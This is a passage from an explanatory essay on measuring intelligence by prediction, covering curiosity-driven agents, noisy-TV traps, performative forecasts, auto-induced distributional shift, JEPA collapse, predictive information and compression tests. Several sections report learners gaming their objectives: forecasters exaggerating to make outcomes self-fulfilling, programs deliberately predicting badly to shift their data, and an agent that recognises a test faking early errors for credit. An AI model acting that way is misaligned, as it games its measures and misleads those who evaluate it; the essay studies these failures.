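This worked in the maze, where the agent sought surprise and found the goal, and in Tetris, where it avoided surprise and survived. On a large map, it caught more than half of the butterflies. But on a small map, an agent that moves at random catches most of them, so dodging butterflies changes the entropy as much as catching them does. There the switching agent settled on dodging, which is the wrong behavior if the goal is to catch butterflies. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, an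 agent trained on the game's real score experienced about as much entropy as one that acted at random. An agent's performance may therefore be almost unrelated to how predictable its experience is.

### Agents that seek surprise

AI researchers more often reward agents for surprise. In games where points are rare, an agent that acts at random may never earn any, so it has nothing to learn from. Rewarding it for prediction errors sends it to places it can't yet predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in 54 simulated environments without rewarding the agents for points or anything else. One version of their agent still got more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. The agents generally avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game,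 which they had already learned to predict.

An agent's average surprise is $H + D$, where $H$ is the entropy of what it observes and $D$ is the penalty for wrong beliefs. Learning removes $D$ but not $H$, so an agent that maximises surprise will end up seeking out whatever has the highest $H$, such as a television showing random noise.

Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms, with the agent in the first and a reward in the last. Agents that worked only for the final reward never found it, while agents that also earned rewards for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random, learning became drastically slower, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

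*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures how much such a distraction damages an agent's knowledge. Its world is a grid of 900 squares, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. The picture is predictable in half of the squares and random on every visit in the other half. No model can get its average error on the random squares below about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, an agent that sought prediction error had learned almost nothing about the predictable squares, where its model's average error was 7.11.

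### Rewarding improvement in prediction

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 1991 and proposed rewarding the agent when its errors shrink, regardless of how large the errors are. If the agent's average error on the television stays at 0.25 from one day to the next, it gets no reward. If its error on a puzzling door falls from 0.25 to 0.05, it gets a reward of 0.20. Once it has mastered the door, it gets no further reward for predicting it.

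Improvement is hard to measure because a single prediction can be better or worse than the last one by luck. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, therefore use two neural networks. One predicts what the agent will see next. The other predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new one, both on a logarithmic scale.

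They tested the method in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. When one wall showed random pixels, their agent visited 1,434 places, more than any rival. When standing idle brought up a random photograph, it visited 1,340, again the most. Results from a version of MountainCar, a game about driving a car up a hill, show both the benefit and the cost. The figures are the share of possible situations that each agent reached:

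| What the agent earns rewards for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error about things the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The method in the bottom row is a popular defence against televisions because an agent normally can't affect what they show. It fails when the agent can. In this test, one of the agent's actions produced the noise, and coverage fell more for the agent using this method than for any other.

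Rewarding improvement gave the best results with noise, but without noise it covered less ground than several rivals. If a pattern is so hard that an agent makes no progress in its first thousand attempts, the reward is zero, just as it is for noise, and the agent may leave just before it would have found the answer. An agent can also keep improving for ever at something trivial, such as memorising a telephone directory. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a related trap, a television that shows an endless series of new images. The logarithmic scale can also encourage agents to pursue fine detail, since reducing an error from 0.0010 to 0.0005 earns as much as reducing one from 0.2 to 0.1.

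### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far, the agents have changed their surroundings by moving about or catching things. A forecast can also change the world just because people believe it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave AI researchers a general framework for such cases, in which a prediction is *performative* if making it can change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the change can make the prediction wrong or make it come true. For example, drivers may fill a road because a traffic app predicted it would be clear, and a newspaper that predicts a bank run may cause one by leading customers to withdraw their money.

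Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the bank as their example. If the newspaper's forecaster announces a probability $p$ of a run, the real probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

A forecast is a *fixed point* if it is correct after everyone has heard it, so that $f(p) = p$. The formula has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three are honest forecasts, but their expected scores differ:

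| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 0.090 | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60.0% | 0.240 | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90.0% | 0.090 | −0.33 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.061 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | minus infinity |

Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain. This slightly overstates the probability, but it makes a run so likely that the forecaster gains more from the extra certainty than it loses by exaggerating. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is about 97%. Both rules are proper, but a proper rule guarantees honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The forecaster doesn't need to want the bank to fail, since it would announce that the bank was safe if that made the outcome even more certain.

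Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly a fixed point. For questions with two outcomes, they can design a scoring rule that brings the forecast arbitrarily close to honesty if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But such a rule penalizes mistakes vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

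A better solution is to change how the forecaster learns. After each announcement, the trainer adjusts the next forecast toward the resulting probability, so the forecaster gets no credit for having moved the outcome. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% next says 47.6% and gradually settles at 10%. One that starts at 70% next says 71.8% and settles at 90%. Both end up honest, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) concludes more generally that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

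When predictions strongly influence the outcomes they predict, repeated retraining may never settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a website that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives videos with higher predictions more prominence. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn it 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds 2 minutes of actual watching. If the first prediction is 0, the next will be 10, 30, 70 and so on without limit. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. In the simplest version, the trainer divides each new prediction by a constant. If the constant is 5, the predictions go 0, 2, 2.8, 3.1 and settle at 3.3. The prediction for a video half as good settles at half that, so the website ends up ranking videos by quality.

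The predictions are very inaccurate, though. When the website predicts 3.3 minutes, people watch for about 17 minutes (10 + 2 × 3.3). The model has learned exactly what matters about the videos, but it would get a terrible accuracy score.

### Learners that shift their own data

Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting machine that people consult about everything. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, an essay about the story, the machine's makers ostensibly set it up to maximise accuracy, but it interferes with the world in ways they didn't intend. When it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise, and many people vote based on its predictions. The narrator fears that it will push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. This recalls Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, since such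 a future would be very regular.

A machine trained for accuracy wouldn't necessarily do this. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggests that the machine's model of the world might include something called the Predict-O-Matic without identifying it as the machine itself. The machine would then have no reason to treat its answers as a way to change events. But its predictions can make the world more predictable even if it isn't trying to. When a phone suggests the next word in a message, some people tap the suggestion because it is convenient. Their messages become training data, the phone suggests the same words more confidently, and people's writing becomes more regular.

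In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether real learning algorithms would exploit this kind of influence. They note that a program that predicts which articles people will click can improve its accuracy either by predicting better or by changing its audience until the clicks are easier to predict.

In their simplest test, nobody reads the predictions. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both then gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A program that always predicts slightly over 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25 on it and none on the other, so it lowers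 its total error by deliberately making a bad prediction.

Programs trained in the ordinary way, by small corrections after each error, almost never learned the trick. Each correction is based only on the current round, where predicting 0.5 is a mistake. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of performance and changed only the training method. They added *population-based training*, in which many programs learn side by side and copies of the best-performing 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Large populations often learned the trick, because a program that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier rounds afterwards, so it survived and was copied.

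This can happen even in a program that doesn't plan ahead. In another test, an agent could cooperate, which lowered its immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained it to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. But with a common training method called Q-learning, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated the time before, and it learned to associate the two.

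Krueger and colleagues built a toy model of a news website in which showing people a topic made them more interested in it, and people who disliked the top article came back less often. The audience was therefore expected to change, and it usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. But population-based training made the audience and its interests change faster. Among programs with more than 60% accuracy, it also produced larger changes at the same level of accuracy.

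As a remedy, they moved the programs between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the news website.

### Models that predict their own summaries

Instead of changing the world, a system can change what counts as a correct prediction. Predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, because nobody needs to know how each leaf on a tree will move. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), a design that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has promoted since 2022, makes predictions about summaries instead. One part of the system, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers. Another part predicts the numbers for one image, or one part of an image, from the numbers for another. If $x$ and $y$ are the two images, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor, the error is

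$$\| P(E(x)) - E(y) \|^2$$

The system learns both $E$ and $P$, so it can reach perfect accuracy without being able to distinguish a dog from a bus. If $E$ gives every image the same summary, such as a list of zeros, and $P$ always predicts that list, the error is exactly 0. AI researchers call this *collapse*.

For years, developers prevented collapse with methods they had found to work in practice. One uses two encoders, a student and a teacher. The student learns to predict the teacher's summaries. The teacher is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the student, which keeps the two from converging on a trivial answer. According to *LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, removing such components from earlier systems leaves their encoders performing at chance.

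LeJEPA adds a second term to the error, called SIGReg, which is smallest when the summaries of different images are spread out like a multidimensional bell curve. SIGReg projects the summaries onto lines in many random directions and measures how far each projection is from an ordinary bell curve. If the summaries are all identical, every projection is a single point and the penalty is large. If they differ in only one respect, some projections are still close to a single point, which also adds to the penalty. Balestriero and LeCun found that with this term they could leave out both the teacher and the predictor without collapse.

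A system can produce varied summaries and still summarise the wrong thing. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Vlad Sobal and colleagues trained such systems on videos of a moving dot, using other protections against collapse. The summaries recorded the dot's position when the background was random noise that changed at every step, but they recorded the background instead when the noise stayed the same throughout each video. A fixed background is much easier to predict than the dot, and because it differs from one video to the next, it also keeps the summaries varied.

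### Faults in the measure and faults in the training

An agent that behaves stupidly after training may only have had a bad training objective. A tester can check whether the accuracy measure is also flawed by scoring what the agent has learned. If the agent has learned little and gets a low score, the measure is working.

The television problem is a fault in training. The agent in the grid of 900 squares was rewarded for errors, learned almost nothing, and did very badly when *Curiosity-Critic* tested it on the predictable squares. It is also a training fault when an agent gives up too soon on a hard pattern because it isn't improving yet. However, improvement would be a risky measure of intelligence, because an agent that can recognise a test could make bad predictions at first and then get credit for "learning" what it already knew.

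The motionless agent in the maze does show a fault in the measure, because it gets an excellent score without knowing anything about the rest of the maze, unless the examiner also asks about the parts it avoids. A collapsed system, like Thornton's robot MIN2, scores well because its model is so crude that almost any picture fits it. Gamez's measure would give such a system a low score because its predictions are so simple, but internal counters can still inflate that score. A fixed set of outside questions is safer, and JEPA developers already use one to test whether an encoder's summaries are good enough to identify what is in a picture.

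Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to deal with, because neither a baseline nor a common list of questions helps. Suppose a baseline forecaster always gives a 10% chance of a bank run, which would be accurate if the newspaper also said 10%. Instead, the newspaper announces that a run is certain, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6%. The newspaper's expected Brier score is 0.054 and the baseline's is 0.767, so the newspaper's skill score is 0.93. The newspaper appears to have foreseen a run that everyone else missed, although its announcement caused most of the risk.

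A tester can prevent this by keeping forecasts secret until the outcome is known. That is practical for a tournament but not for a robot or an animal, whose predictions guide what it does next. Some self-fulfilling predictions are also legitimate. Someone who says "I'll be at the station at six" is usually right because they go to the station, and people need such predictions to plan their day.

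## Weight predictions by difficulty

A good weighting would give credit for predicting signals that are hard to predict but still predictable. A tester learns little when an agent correctly predicts that an always-lit lamp will be lit, because anything could do that, or when it fails to predict a fair coin, because nothing could do better than chance.

Weighting predictions by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a signal, would give the lamp very little weight but random noise the most. Bialek and Tishby note in *Predictive Information* that this measure is closer to what people mean by randomness than to what they mean by complexity.

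Subtracting a baseline removes the credit for pure noise, but not for noise mixed with a pattern. Take a million digits in which every second digit comes from a coin toss and the others simply alternate:

`0 ? 1 ? 0 ? 1 ?`

Someone who notices the alternation will be right 75% of the time. The baseline is 50%, so their skill score is 0.5. The shortest program for the whole signal is about 500,000 bits long, because it has to store every coin toss. Skill multiplied by complexity gives 250,000. A perfect predictor of a subtle pattern whose shortest program has 1,000 bits would score only 1,000. Predicting the trivial pattern scores 250 times higher only because the noise makes the program longer.

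### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, separate pattern from noise by asking how much a signal's past reveals about its future. They call this quantity *predictive information*. If $H$ is entropy, now measured in bits, then

$$I_{\text{pred}} = H(\text{past}) + H(\text{future}) - H(\text{past and future together})$$

Whatever the past and the future have in common appears twice in the first two terms and once in the third, so the subtraction leaves exactly the shared part. Here are the results for ten steps of past and ten of future:

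| Signal | Past | Future | Together | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp that is always lit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A fair coin | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 bits |
| A beam that points north, east, south and west in turn, from an unknown start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 bits |

Before looking at the beam, an observer faces four equally likely possibilities, or 2 bits of uncertainty. After one glance, the observer can predict everything that follows. Longer cycles carry more predictive information; a seven-step cycle carries 2.8 bits. The half-random digits carry 2 bits, like the beam, because an observer who watches long enough can work out which of the four positions in the pattern comes next. The coin tosses add no predictive information, however many there are.

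Predictive information is also the average advantage, in logarithmic score, that an ideal forecaster gains from having seen the past. This advantage covers the whole future, so predicting the beam earns 2 bits in total. If a tester instead scored each turn separately, against a baseline that always gives each direction a 25% chance, an agent would earn 2 bits per turn and could earn unlimited credit by predicting the beam for long enough.

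For some signals, longer observation provides more information about the future. If $K$ unknown numbers govern a signal, its predictive information after $N$ observations is roughly $(K/2)\log_2 N$ bits. A coin with an unknown bias has one such number, so 1,000 tosses provide about 5 bits about the future and a million tosses about 10. Almost everything else in the record of tosses is useless for prediction. Bialek and Tishby cite analyses of long written texts in which predictive information grows faster, with the square root of the length. A reader can learn how letters form words from a few dozen letters, and also how words form phrases from hundreds.

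This solves the problem of noise, but predictive information describes the signal, not the predictor, so a tester would still have to find out how much of that information an agent uses. It also leaves out how much computation prediction takes, which Bialek and colleagues deliberately set aside. Suppose a counter begins at an unknown number, goes up by one at each step, and starts over after 1,048,576. Its predictive information is 20 bits. The output of a program that turns a secret 20-bit number into random-looking digits also has about 20 bits, given a long enough past. Predicting the counter only requires adding one, while predicting the program's output could require trying about a million secret numbers.

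*Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (2009) defines a signal's predictability as the accuracy of the best predictor in a given class, and considers a series of ever larger classes. This suggests that a tester could define difficulty as the gap in accuracy between simple predictors and powerful ones. The gap is zero for both the lamp and the coin, because simple and powerful predictors alike get 100% on the lamp and 50% on the coin. For the program with the secret number, simple predictors get about 50% and powerful ones nearly 100%. The best accuracy of all possible programs is not computable, so in practice the tester has to use the best predictors anyone has found, which means that a signal nobody has worked out yet will look like noise.

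### Bi-predictability

An agent that acts also helps to determine what it will observe next. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* proposes a ratio for this case, called *bi-predictability*:

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

$S$ is the agent's present state or observation, $A$ is its action and $S'$ is the result. The numerator is the *mutual information* between the result and the state and action that preceded it, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Predictive information is the mutual information between past and future. In any non-quantum system, $P$ is at most 0.5, because the mutual information between two variables cannot exceed the information in either one.

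The numerator splits into two parts:

$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'\,|\,S)$$

$I(S;S')$ is the information that the current state gives about the next state without the action, and $I(A;S'\,|\,S)$ is the information that the action adds. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off and then stays that way, while an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press a disconnected button. The environment contributes 1 bit and the action none. If the button is connected so that pressing it switches the lamp, the lamp's current state alone gives no information about its next state, so the environment contributes nothing and the action 1 bit. $P$ is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.33, in both cases, so only the separate terms show which agent controls the lamp.

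The measured values make $P$ a poor candidate for a measure of intelligence. $P$ averaged just under 0.48 in 600 simulations of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another, which can swing chaotically) and 0.33 for 21 trained programs that controlled a simulated running robot, so the pendulum would count as more intelligent than the programs. The paper defines intelligence as learning, monitoring how well the learning works, and changing what one observes and does when it stops working. It doesn't propose $P$ as a measure of intelligence.

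Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, call the drop below 0.5 the cost of being an agent. If an action depends on what the agent observes, it partly repeats information that the observation already contains, so $P$ must be lower than 0.5. This argument is correct, but it doesn't determine how much lower. Both button-pressers also get 0.33 even though they ignore their surroundings, so that value isn't unique to agents that respond to their surroundings.

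The ratio may be more useful for detecting disturbances. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the running robot in 168 trials, for example by adding noise to its sensors. A monitor that tracked $P$ and three related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while one that tracked only reward detected 44%. Part of this advantage probably comes from tracking four signals instead of one.

The split is the part that is useful to a tester, but it has to cover the right period. When an agent that has arranged a pack of cards and memorised the order turns over a card, its action doesn't influence which card appears, so its successful prediction counts as the environment's predictability. The tester can see the agent's contribution only by treating the arranging and the turning over as one step. The split also describes what an ideal observer, rather than the agent, could predict from the action. An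 agent that presses buttons at random may have a large effect on its surroundings without being able to predict any of it.

### The C-Test

An examiner who writes the questions can make sure that each has a pattern, then grade the patterns by difficulty. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague did this in the C-Test, their test of letter sequences.

Every sequence has more than one possible continuation. As *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* points out, most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula

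$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ = 1 to 4, and then 58. The usual reason for preferring 10 is that "add 2" is a far simpler rule. The C-Test therefore uses only sequences for which one explanation is much simpler than all the others.

To measure simplicity, the test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a version that can be computed, due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, give the formula:

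$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, \text{length}(p) + \log \text{time}(p, x) \,\}$$

Here $p$ is any program that produces the sequence $x$. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of program length. A 100-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 110, while a 90-bit program that takes about a billion steps has a total of 120, so the 100-bit program is the simpler explanation by this measure. A search for the lowest total can eventually stop, because a program that has run for too long can no longer have the lowest total.

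The C-Test gives sensible results for people, and their scores are closely related to IQ. In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test. But the way the test grades questions by difficulty has a weakness when machines take it. A program could try possible explanations in order of $Kt$ until one fits, and the same program could answer harder questions just by running on a faster computer.

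### Compression tests

Matt Mahoney proposed testing programs by how far they can compress ordinary text, which requires no specially written questions. A compressor predicts each character from the ones before it and gives shorter codes to more probable characters. A character given a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one given 1/32 takes 5 bits. The size of the compressed file is therefore the predictor's total logarithmic score in bits, with the sign reversed.

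In 2007, according to Legg and Hutter, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can use their knowledge of the world, needed about 1. The Hutter Prize is a contest to compress a 1 GB extract from Wikipedia (100 MB before 2020). The size of the decompression program counts too, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside it. Large language models now need less than 1 bit per character, but only if the size of the model, often many gigabytes, isn't counted.

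Compressed size accounts for difficulty quite well without explicit weights. Text that is very easy to predict adds almost nothing to any good compressor's output, and random data adds the same amount to every compressor's output. If one program compresses a file to 20 MB and another to 15 MB, adding 1 MB of random data to the file changes the results to 21 and 16 MB, and the difference is still 5 MB. Differences in size therefore come only from material that one program predicted better than the other. Ratios are less reliable, because the random data changes 20/15 to 21/16.

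Legg and Hutter report the criticism that a powerful compressor might be hard to turn into a general artificial intelligence. Mahoney answers that a program that could compress dialogue extremely well could predict which replies a person is likely to give, so it could produce plausible replies. However, the compression test rewards stored knowledge as much as the ability to learn, and it can't be given to animals such as crows.

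### Giving harder environments more weight

An agent's total score across a set of environments depends on how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter's formula halves an environment's weight with every extra bit of complexity. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that this misapplies Occam's razor, the rule that the shorter of two explanations that fit the evidence is usually better. The rule is for choosing between answers, but the environments in a test are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight.

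Harder environments cannot always get more weight, because with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights have to shrink towards zero as complexity increases. Hibbard avoids this by setting an upper limit on complexity. With ten levels of difficulty, for example, a tester could weight each level by its number, so that the hardest counted for 10/55 of the total, or 18%. If the weights halved at each level instead, the hardest would count for 0.1% and the easiest for half.

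Weighting all environments equally can make the test useless. For example, if all eight sequences of three binary digits are equally likely, the next digit is always as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever came before it, so every predictor gets an average of 1.5 digits right. Hibbard proves a similar result for agents that act. In a certain large set of finite environments, with equal weights for environments of the same size, all agents have the same measured intelligence because the past gives no information about the future.

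Zhu and Kinzel show in *Anti-Predictable Sequences* that for any predictor that beats random guessing on one sequence, there is another sequence, no more complicated, on which it does worse than random guessing by the same margin. A good predictor therefore relies on assumptions about which sequences are likely, and a tester who chooses weights makes such assumptions too.

### Adversarial sequence prediction

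Rivals in business or war try to be unpredictable. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* models this as a game between a predictor and an *evader*. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time and then see what the other chose. The predictor wins if the digits match; otherwise the evader wins. The predictor *learns* the evader if it wins every round from some point on.

Suppose an evader starts with 0 and afterwards plays the opposite of the predictor's last prediction. One predictor always says 1. Another alternates, starting with 1:

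| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that always says 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evader's reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor that alternates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evader's reply | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor that always says 1 never wins. The alternating predictor loses the first round and wins all the others, so it learns this evader. But it would lose every round to an evader that played 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on.

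A much stronger predictor works by simulation. In round $n$, it runs the first $n$ programs on a list of all programs, each for a limited time. It keeps those that would have made every choice the evader has made so far, and predicts the next move of the first one left. If the real evader is number 500 on the list, some of the 499 programs before it may match its choices for a while and then cause a wrong prediction. Each can do this only once, because a wrong prediction eliminates it. The predictor therefore makes a limited number of mistakes, provided that from some round on, its time limit is always long enough for the evader's program to finish.

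The same method works for an evader that can simulate all its possible opponents. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources. In his experiments, simpler programs recorded their opponent's habits in tables, and the winner of each round got a larger table while the loser got a smaller one. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the table space. More frequent random moves could prevent this. A player that chooses truly at random wins half the rounds whatever its opponent does.

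*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) restates an intelligence measure that Hibbard based on the game in 2011, and corrects a small error in it. The measure sorts evaders into levels by how fast their running time grows as the game goes on. With three levels, for instance, the limits for round $n$ might be $n^2$, $n^3$ and $2^n$ steps. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns every evader. If it learns all the evaders that stay within $n^3$ steps but fails against one that needs $2^n$, it scores 2. The levels are nested, so a predictor that fails against a single evader at level 1 scores 0, even if it learns all the others.

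This measure gives credit for the right kind of difficulty. A lamp that is always lit is an evader of the lowest level. Coin tosses don't qualify, because an evader has to be a program that follows rules, so there are always rules to discover. Unlike predictive information, the measure also accounts for how much calculation it takes to produce the signal.

It also has serious faults as a measure of intelligence. A predictor gets the same score whether it stops making mistakes after ten rounds or after a trillion. The predictor's running time doesn't count either, so the simulating predictor can score extremely high even if each prediction takes longer than the age of the universe. Alexander and Hibbard suggest variants in which a predictor only has to win more than half of the rounds, or in which it also states its confidence. They concede that a system may be bad at this game but very intelligent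 at other things.

### Other scales for the same game

Alexander and Hibbard argue that the original measure combines two ideas that are worth separating. The first is to judge a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it learns to predict can grow. The second is a particular, somewhat arbitrary way of turning those growth rates into numbers.

They prove that ordinary numbers cannot do this job properly. Suppose every growth rate had a number, that faster growth always had a larger one, and that the numbers had no upper limit. Then there would be functions $f_0, f_1, f_2$ and so on with numbers above 0, 1, 2 and so on. Define a new function $g(n) = f_0(n) + f_1(n) + \dots + f_n(n)$. It eventually outgrows every function on the list, so its number would have to be larger than every whole number, and no ordinary number is. The alternatives have drawbacks of their own:

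| Scale | Example of a score | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's original list | 7 | A difference of one level has little meaning |
| Big-O notation | $O(n^2)$ | It sorts predictors into classes without giving them numbers |
| Ordinal numbers | $\omega^2$ | All sufficiently strong predictors get the same score, infinity |
| Surreal numbers | An infinite surreal number | It depends on a mathematical object that nobody can explicitly construct |

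A predictor belongs to the class $O(n^2)$ if it learns every evader whose running time is at most some constant times $n^2$. Ordinal numbers continue the whole numbers past infinity, and $\omega$ is the first infinite ordinal. One of Alexander and Hibbard's scales matches ordinals to time limits, with $\omega$ corresponding to $n$ steps, $\omega \cdot 2$ to $2n$, $\omega^2$ to $n^2$ and $\omega^\omega$ to $n^n$.

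None of these is a ratio scale of the kind Gamez wants. That is a problem only for measures with no upper limit on difficulty, so an examiner who stops at level 10 can use ordinary numbers.

No program can calculate the original measure, or even decide in every case which of two predictors ranks higher. For any program $M$, we can build a predictor that predicts 1 until $M$ finishes and then switches to a much better strategy. $M$ must finish for this predictor to rank above one that always predicts 1. A program that could compare any two predictors could therefore determine whether any program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. In practice, examiners would have to hold tournaments with fixed time limits, and Hibbard proposed such contests between AI systems in his original paper on the game.

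### What the best possible predictor can do

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that learns almost any pattern quickly. It gives every program that could be generating the data a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits, and predicts by a weighted vote. As the data come in, it lowers the weights of programs that predicted them badly.

A short calculation shows how good this is. If the true source is a program of $K$ bits, it has a weight of at least $2^{-K}$ in the vote. The ideal predictor's probability for the whole of the data is therefore at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that the true source gives. After taking logarithms:

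$$\text{total loss of the ideal predictor} \le \text{total loss of someone who knows the source} + K$$

Loss is the logarithmic score in bits with its sign reversed. If the source is a 100-bit program, the ideal predictor loses at most 100 bits from not knowing the source, however long the sequence runs. If the source is also deterministic, the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of 50% or less at most 100 times, since each such prediction adds at least 1 bit of loss. Solomonoff's own bound limits the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities to $K \ln 2 / 2$, or about 35 for this 100-bit program.

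No computer can run this predictor, because running it would require knowing what every possible program eventually produces. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable predictor can replace it. For any predictor $p$, a program can run $p$ and output the opposite of each digit it predicts. The resulting sequence is barely more complex than $p$, yet $p$ gets every digit wrong. If $p$ gives probabilities, the program can output whichever digit $p$ rates less likely, and $p$ will do no better than coin-tossing.

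Therefore, every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. Legg shows that this also limits what mathematicians can prove. Working from any fixed set of axioms, they cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to a complexity of $n$ bits, once $n$ is large enough. He estimates the limit is around 1,000 bits.

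These results are less discouraging than they sound. Legg also proves that one simple program can learn every sequence whose $n$th digit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. Hibbard compares this with an estimate that the universe has performed at most $10^{120}$ operations. Since $2^n$ exceeds that number once $n$ passes about 400, the program could learn any sequence that anything in the universe could generate. However, the program itself would take too long to run.

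Legg's proof means that no agent can get a perfect score in every possible environment, so a score always depends on which environments the tester chooses. The proof also gives the tester a reason to choose them without looking inside the agent. Anyone with a copy of an AI system can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong, but nobody can do this to a person or a crow, because nobody can copy their brains. The AI system's failure on such a sequence therefore wouldn't show how its intelligence compares with theirs.

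## Check whether accuracy on one task goes with other abilities

Nobody can test an agent on everything, so a practical measure has to use a sample of tasks and assume that results on the sample indicate something about the rest. This works fairly well for people. Someone who is good at continuing a series of shapes is usually better than average at arithmetic and vocabulary too, so a short test provides information about many abilities. If accurate prediction went with other abilities in the same way, a tester could score agents on whatever predictions were easiest to collect. Some studies suggest that it does, but others have found nearly perfect predictors that fail when the task changes slightly.

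### Guessing words and forecasting hurricanes

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested people on the same task in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). Players on a website read a random passage from the internet, guessing each token before seeing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, then one of the best language models, got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which is 1,400 times smaller, beat every player.

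Practice hardly helped. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they all scored between 26% and 32%. The low scores were partly due to the format, since many tokens are odd fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

They also tried to compare probabilities. In a second game, players saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, and chose one of eleven probabilities for each pair. Across 1,640 answers, people had a worse logarithmic score than GPT-2 small, a model about the size of GPT-Neo-125M. This result is rough because it penalises people for stating probabilities badly as well as for guessing words badly. It is still more reliable than an earlier estimate that put people well ahead of GPT-3. For that estimate, researchers asked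 people how human machine-written sentences seemed, then extended a curve far beyond the models they had tested.

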